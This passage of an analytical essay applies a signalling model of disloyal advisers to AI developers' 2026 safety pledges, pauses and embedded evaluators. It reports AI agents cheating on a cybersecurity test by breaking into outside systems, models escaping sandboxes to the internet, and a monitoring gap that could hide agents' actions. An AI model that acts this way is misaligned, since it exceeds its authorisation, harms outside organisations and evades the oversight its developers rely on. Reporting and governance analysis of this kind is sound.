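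Other statements focused more on competition. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than binding the company in advance.

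Critics answered that a pledge was supposed to hold in exactly these conditions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from any AI developer worthless. He asks why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic could not.

Whether this broke a promise depends on how one reads the 2023 policy. The policy allowed for amendments, and Anthropic announced this one openly, before the company had reached the higher levels. But it had told readers to expect mostly small changes, and it called this one "a comprehensive rewrite". Anyone who had relied on the words "we commit to pause" learned that the company could withdraw that commitment before the hardest cases arose.

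### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said

OpenAI promises to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping our development or deployment" of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI itself decides when a risk is unacceptable and whether to slow down or stop. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, also sets capability thresholds, and one of them contributed to a pause in August 2026. By then, the company was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

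Semafor reported in its article on Anthropic's rewrite that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single AI company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

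According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It did this immediately after the incident, restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume.

For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, but only on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, as was much work on an upcoming model called Astra. On 7 August the company had determined that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It gave this and the Hugging Face incident as its reasons for slowing down.

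The company said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no monetary figure. It estimated that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Before the incident, it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule it out within 30 minutes.

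Outsiders could check some of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of them, documented what the agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. But the public evidence for the length and extent of the pause is OpenAI's own account.

### OpenAI's second pause

The second pause was shorter but broader in scope. In September, an OpenAI research model took advantage of a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them internally.

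OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. If that date is right, OpenAI kept training for more than two weeks after the incident, but the date could easily be an error for the 20th.

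During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired these and found no route that agents could trivially use without its monitors noticing. It also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, a restriction that continued after the pause.

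OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the two groups had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

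The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### Anthropic's halted tests and training

Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, after its Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off and then entered outside organisations' real systems. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By early October, METR was investigating the incidents, according to Tom's Guide.

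These halts came after version 3.0 had removed the unconditional pledge, so Anthropic paused part of its work without a binding promise. They were much narrower than the general stop in scaling that the 2023 policy described.

### A call to slow down and an accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to develop advanced models more slowly. Researchers had recently left his company and warned that AI could threaten human survival. His first step was to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

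Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The government imposed no new rules. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

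Outside evaluators may not be able to tell when a pause is necessary. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said they become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Anthropic gave the same difficulty as a reason for dropping fixed thresholds.

Another difficulty is that nobody has settled who should pay evaluators, most of which are small nonprofits. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, but some evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

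### Are the evaluators in place?

Six METR staff were working inside Anthropic by 15 October. They had office space, company equipment and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic feared details of the design would leak because evaluators may also work for other companies.

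Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but it cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what it removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

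Other evaluators may get less freedom than METR, which has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising contracts with evaluators.

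OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo planned to have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training had encouraged models to work secretly against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

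OpenAI says these arrangements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi accepts this may be true and approves of the four choices. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge, because they give evaluators only the access each assessment needs, while Altman had promised employee-level access.

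## How closely does an AI developer fit the model?

An AI developer resembles Sobel's disloyal adviser fairly closely when it reports the results of its own safety tests, and less closely when it promises to pause.

Writers on AI disagree about how suspicious outsiders should be. After Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, said that AI companies promise expensive safety measures for later and then "renege as soon as the bill comes due". thezvi quotes him at length. *fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the stakes are too high for outsiders to read developers' safety claims leniently. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, instead blames a competitive market in which companies write their own rules. Rosenstock (2023),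 in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to AI, asking how a community's use of a message gives it meaning. None of these writers made the feature-by-feature judgements or did the arithmetic below.

### What a developer shares with the adviser

Developers' aims are only partly hidden. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, says that few people trust the industry, or the safety advocates who come from inside it. But everyone knows that a company wants to make money, and its staff would suffer in an AI catastrophe like everyone else. Outsiders don't know how much money it would give up to reduce the risk. A developer is therefore closer to Morris's waiter, who wants to sell fish, than to Sobel's enemy, who gains whatever the guest loses. A developer's aims can also change, whereas Sobel's adviser has the same character throughout. *Mapping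 Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow.

The small promises also match the model only partly. Many are easy to keep, but outsiders often can't tell whether a developer kept them, whereas the guest knows within a few bites whether the waiter told the truth. A promise that nobody can check gives a careful listener no reason to raise her estimate of the developer's loyalty, though it may still impress people who take companies at their word.

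The waiter knows exactly which dinner is the wedding, but people can foresee an AI developer's key decision only in outline, so this match is partial too. Anthropic's 2023 policy described the conditions for a pause, and critics expected from the start that the company would find it hard to stop. Nobody knows when that decision will come, and there may never be one clear moment for it. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single event to set off an alarm.

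The size of the gain fits the model well. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards even six weeks as a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

However, the waiter profits at the wedding only because the guest believes him, whereas a developer that breaks a pause pledge gains time on its rivals whether or not anyone believed the pledge. Trust helps the developer in other ways. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the company's commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments might have considered stricter ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic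 employee, agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but said that the commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work.

Outsiders usually check a developer's claims late, if at all, which also fits the model well. In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal inquired, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A false claim that a model is safe could go undetected for longer, because a dangerous model may do no visible harm for months.

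The hardest question is how much a developer would still need its reputation after the key decision. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks something similar about the United States government, which might want to reassure its adversaries that it won't use powerful AI to dominate them. The paper concludes that the reputational damage from breaking a public promise is probably too small, by itself, to make the promise believable. A developer with a large and permanent lead might also have little use for trust. A developer only a few months ahead would still need customers and staff, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists both as reasons for a company to protect its reputation. The model therefore fits well only if one decision could put a developer far ahead of everyone else.

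### Changing a promise and misreporting a test

A developer can openly revise a promise before having to act on it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anyone who heard about the revision knew not to rely on the old pledge, so the company did not deceive them about what it would do next. thezvi thinks Anthropic showed more integrity by breaking its commitments officially than it would have by breaking them silently later. He still thinks it broke promises people had relied on and should answer for that, even if the new policy is better.

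The case for deception is stronger for the period before the revision. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Thomas says staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025. But in the version it published that May, Anthropic still said it would pause training if the required security was not ready.

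If the company's leaders already expected to drop the pledge, they misled people who took that sentence as settled. They would meet Sobel's test for deception, because mentioning the discussion would have left readers closer to the truth. But companies discuss many changes they never make. Thomas says there was no definite point when the decision was made, and thezvi reports that the board approved the changes only shortly before the announcement.

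Careful readers also had some warning. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic widened its escape clause in the second version of the policy. From then on, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

Safety reports fit Sobel's model much better. A developer tests an AI model and announces whether it has reached a dangerous level. The developer knows more than its listeners, and governments and customers may have to act on the announcement before they can check it.

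Williams and Freund explain that the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason to misreport, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. A strict promise can therefore make the reports it depends on less believable. Dropping the pledge removed one motive for playing down danger, though Anthropic still has customers to reassure. Williams and Freund add that the company will largely be "grading its own homework", because it decides what to remove from its published reports and has to accept an outside review only in narrow circumstances.

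A developer usually wants to say that its model is safe, so it gives stronger evidence of good faith when it announces something inconvenient. OpenAI did this when it said that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold. But some people suspect the opposite bias. They think that talk of danger helps to sell AI, so a developer that calls its model dangerous may be serving its own interests. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, treats developers' warnings as something the industry has been repeating since 2019.

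Honest mistakes give a developer the same cover they give an insider in the stock market. Suppose 100 developers each have a dangerous model. Ninety are honest, but their tests miss the danger 20% of the time. The other ten always hide it. Eighteen honest developers and ten dishonest ones then announce that their models are safe. When the danger is discovered, there is a 64% chance that a developer who made this announcement was honest. If the tests missed only 2% of dangers, the chance would be about 15%.

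Better tests would therefore help expose dishonest developers as well as dangerous models. Anthropic's biology tests, which were inconclusive, are far from good enough to do this.

A developer can also mislead people with accurate results. *fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* is about developers' efforts to limit what outside evaluators examine and to frame what they report. If evaluators may look only for biological risks, for example, and truthfully report finding none, readers still learn little about whether the model would try to escape its developer's control.

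### Other explanations for a broken pledge

A developer might break a pledge for several reasons, each of which predicts something different. It may have been waiting for the right moment to exploit people's trust. It may have meant the promise but later come under pressure from close rivals. Its leaders may have changed, or it may be careless.

| Explanation | What happens to small promises | How the developer retreats from the large one |
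|---|---|---|
| It was waiting to exploit trust | It keeps them carefully, especially those that outsiders can check | It says nothing until it has to act on the promise |
| Competition overtook a sincere promise | It keeps those it can afford | It weakens the promise as rivals catch up, and other developers do the same |
| New leaders have other aims | It keeps them until the leaders change, then drops several | It retreats soon after a change of leaders or owners |
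| It is careless | It misses some that were easy to keep | It notices late that it cannot do what it promised |

The visible lapses count against the first explanation because they look more like carelessness than patient scheming. An adviser who is saving his credibility for one large lie should avoid small failures. The companies that Wang and colleagues scored showed evidence of meeting only about half of their White House commitments. According to KTVU, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

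A developer's failures don't rule out scheming, though. Containing an advanced model is difficult, so failing to do it isn't quite like a waiter lying about an ordinary dinner. A dishonest company can also be incompetent. And if people compare developers, a company can look trustworthy just by failing less often than its rivals.

Anthropic's open revision is stronger evidence against the first explanation. The deceptive tactic works only if the listener still trusts the adviser at the key decision, and Anthropic gave up some of that trust before it reached the higher thresholds. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 1 in 4 chance that the company was waiting to exploit people's trust. If she thinks such a company would be only a fifth as likely as any other to announce an early retreat, she should lower her estimate to 1 in 16.

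The one-fifth figure is a guess, and a suspicious reader could reasonably choose a number closer to 1. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the pledge had already helped Anthropic with critics and recruits. A company that expected to have to pause soon might also have preferred to face the criticism in February, when it could still present the change as a matter of principle.

Competition fits the timing and the reasons Anthropic gave. Williams and Freund think the problem is real, but say the company should respond by pushing harder for regulation. Gallagher extends the argument to the whole industry, citing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and adds that the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the commercial stakes. On this view, the commitments can fail without anyone being negligent or dishonest.

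But Anthropic should have expected competition. Yudkowsky says he never had any confidence in the policy, and other critics had predicted years earlier that competitive pressure would erode such commitments. A company that sincerely promises something it should know it can't deliver is being careless, so these two explanations overlap. Thomas comes close to saying this. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its employees, himself included, made the commitments sound much firmer than made sense.

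A change of leadership is a weaker explanation for the revision. Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, still runs the company, though responsibility for the policy did partly pass to someone new. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. New shareholders can't explain the revision, because the company's shares began trading nine months later, but they could still affect what the company does next.

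This evidence is mostly about Anthropic, which had made the clearest promise. OpenAI's promise is looser, so it has less to retreat from openly, and we can infer little about its intentions from the fact that it hasn't done so.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for policymakers, uses the term *costly signals* for pledges that would harm a developer if it broke them. A pause is better evidence than a promise because the developer has already given something up, whatever it does later.

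OpenAI's two pauses followed security failures, so it may have had little choice. Anthropic's November decision is more informative in this respect. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights.

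Anthropic gave up staff time on capabilities work as well as six weeks of pretraining. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley listed the movement of researchers among several further sacrifices that people had overlooked.

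Tech Trenches is less impressed, because outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic had already told potential investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The newsletter accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later said that holding Mythos back had probably used up much of a lead of several months, which would make it a larger sacrifice than the November delay.

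Other facts also make the November delay a smaller sacrifice. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time. The company has a commercial reason to protect its weights from thieves. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

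Even a pause that requires a large sacrifice distinguishes loyal developers from disloyal ones only if the disloyal ones would not also pause. Suppose that a developer loses 2 units of value by pausing, and that the pause raises by five percentage points the chance that governments will let it regulate itself at the key decision. If that freedom is worth 20 to a disloyal developer, the pause gains it only 1, so it won't pause. If the freedom is worth 100, the pause gains it 5, so it pauses just as a loyal developer would. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty when the later prize is larger, as in the example of the dinner and the wedding.

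The pauses of 2026 are therefore evidence of restraint, but only mild evidence of how a developer would behave with far more at stake. In April thezvi promised to admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever gave up something important to pause for an extended period. After the November delay, he wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act.

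### How to make the key decision safer

The most direct remedy is for outsiders to check the important claim before anyone acts on it. Suppose a developer would gain 100 by going ahead on a false safety report, and would then lose future trust worth 40. Without a check, it lies. If evaluators catch the lie in time, the developer gains nothing and still loses the trust. Evaluators need to catch it more than 60% of the time for lying to leave the developer worse off on average. If the developer had only 50 to gain, the threshold would be 20%.

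A developer that has passed many small checks still needs to be checked on large matters, and the evaluators have to be free to choose their own questions. Amodei wants American law to require embedded evaluators and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.

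The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* calls for independent oversight and enforceable standards, and describes voluntary commitments as only a start.

Evaluators with inside access can learn things that an outsider could not work out from a company's promises. METR, for example, studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

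A second remedy is to make a developer's rivals stop too, so that it gains less by going ahead. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has begun by voluntarily waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. He concedes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes stopping altogether partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. An American law would therefore reduce the gain from going ahead but not remove it.

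A rule that applied to every company would also make honest reporting less damaging. A company that has to stop when it finds a danger, while its competitors carry on, has a strong reason not to find one. It would have less to fear from its own tests if the same finding stopped its competitors too.

The third remedy is to divide the decision into parts, so that an adviser gains less from any one lie. In the earlier example, a wedding with a stake of 20 was worth 7.8 more to a disloyal waiter with a reputation of 0.8 than to a known enemy. Suppose the guest divides the wedding order into equal parts and finds out whether the waiter told the truth about each part before she orders the next. Solving the game backwards as before gives these figures.

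| Number of equal parts | What the waiter's reputation is worth to him |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.4 |

A developer could split one large decision into smaller ones by training a model in stages or releasing it to gradually larger groups. Anthropic's 14-day wait also gives people time to look for problems before the next step. But safety work is exempt from the wait, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

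Dividing the decision shrinks the waiter's gain only because the guest learns the truth between one part and the next. If outsiders can't check each stage before the next begins, division could make matters worse. The danger might then grow gradually, as Painter feared, through steps that each look too small to stop. It also does little good to divide the decision if the first stage could cause irreversible harm.
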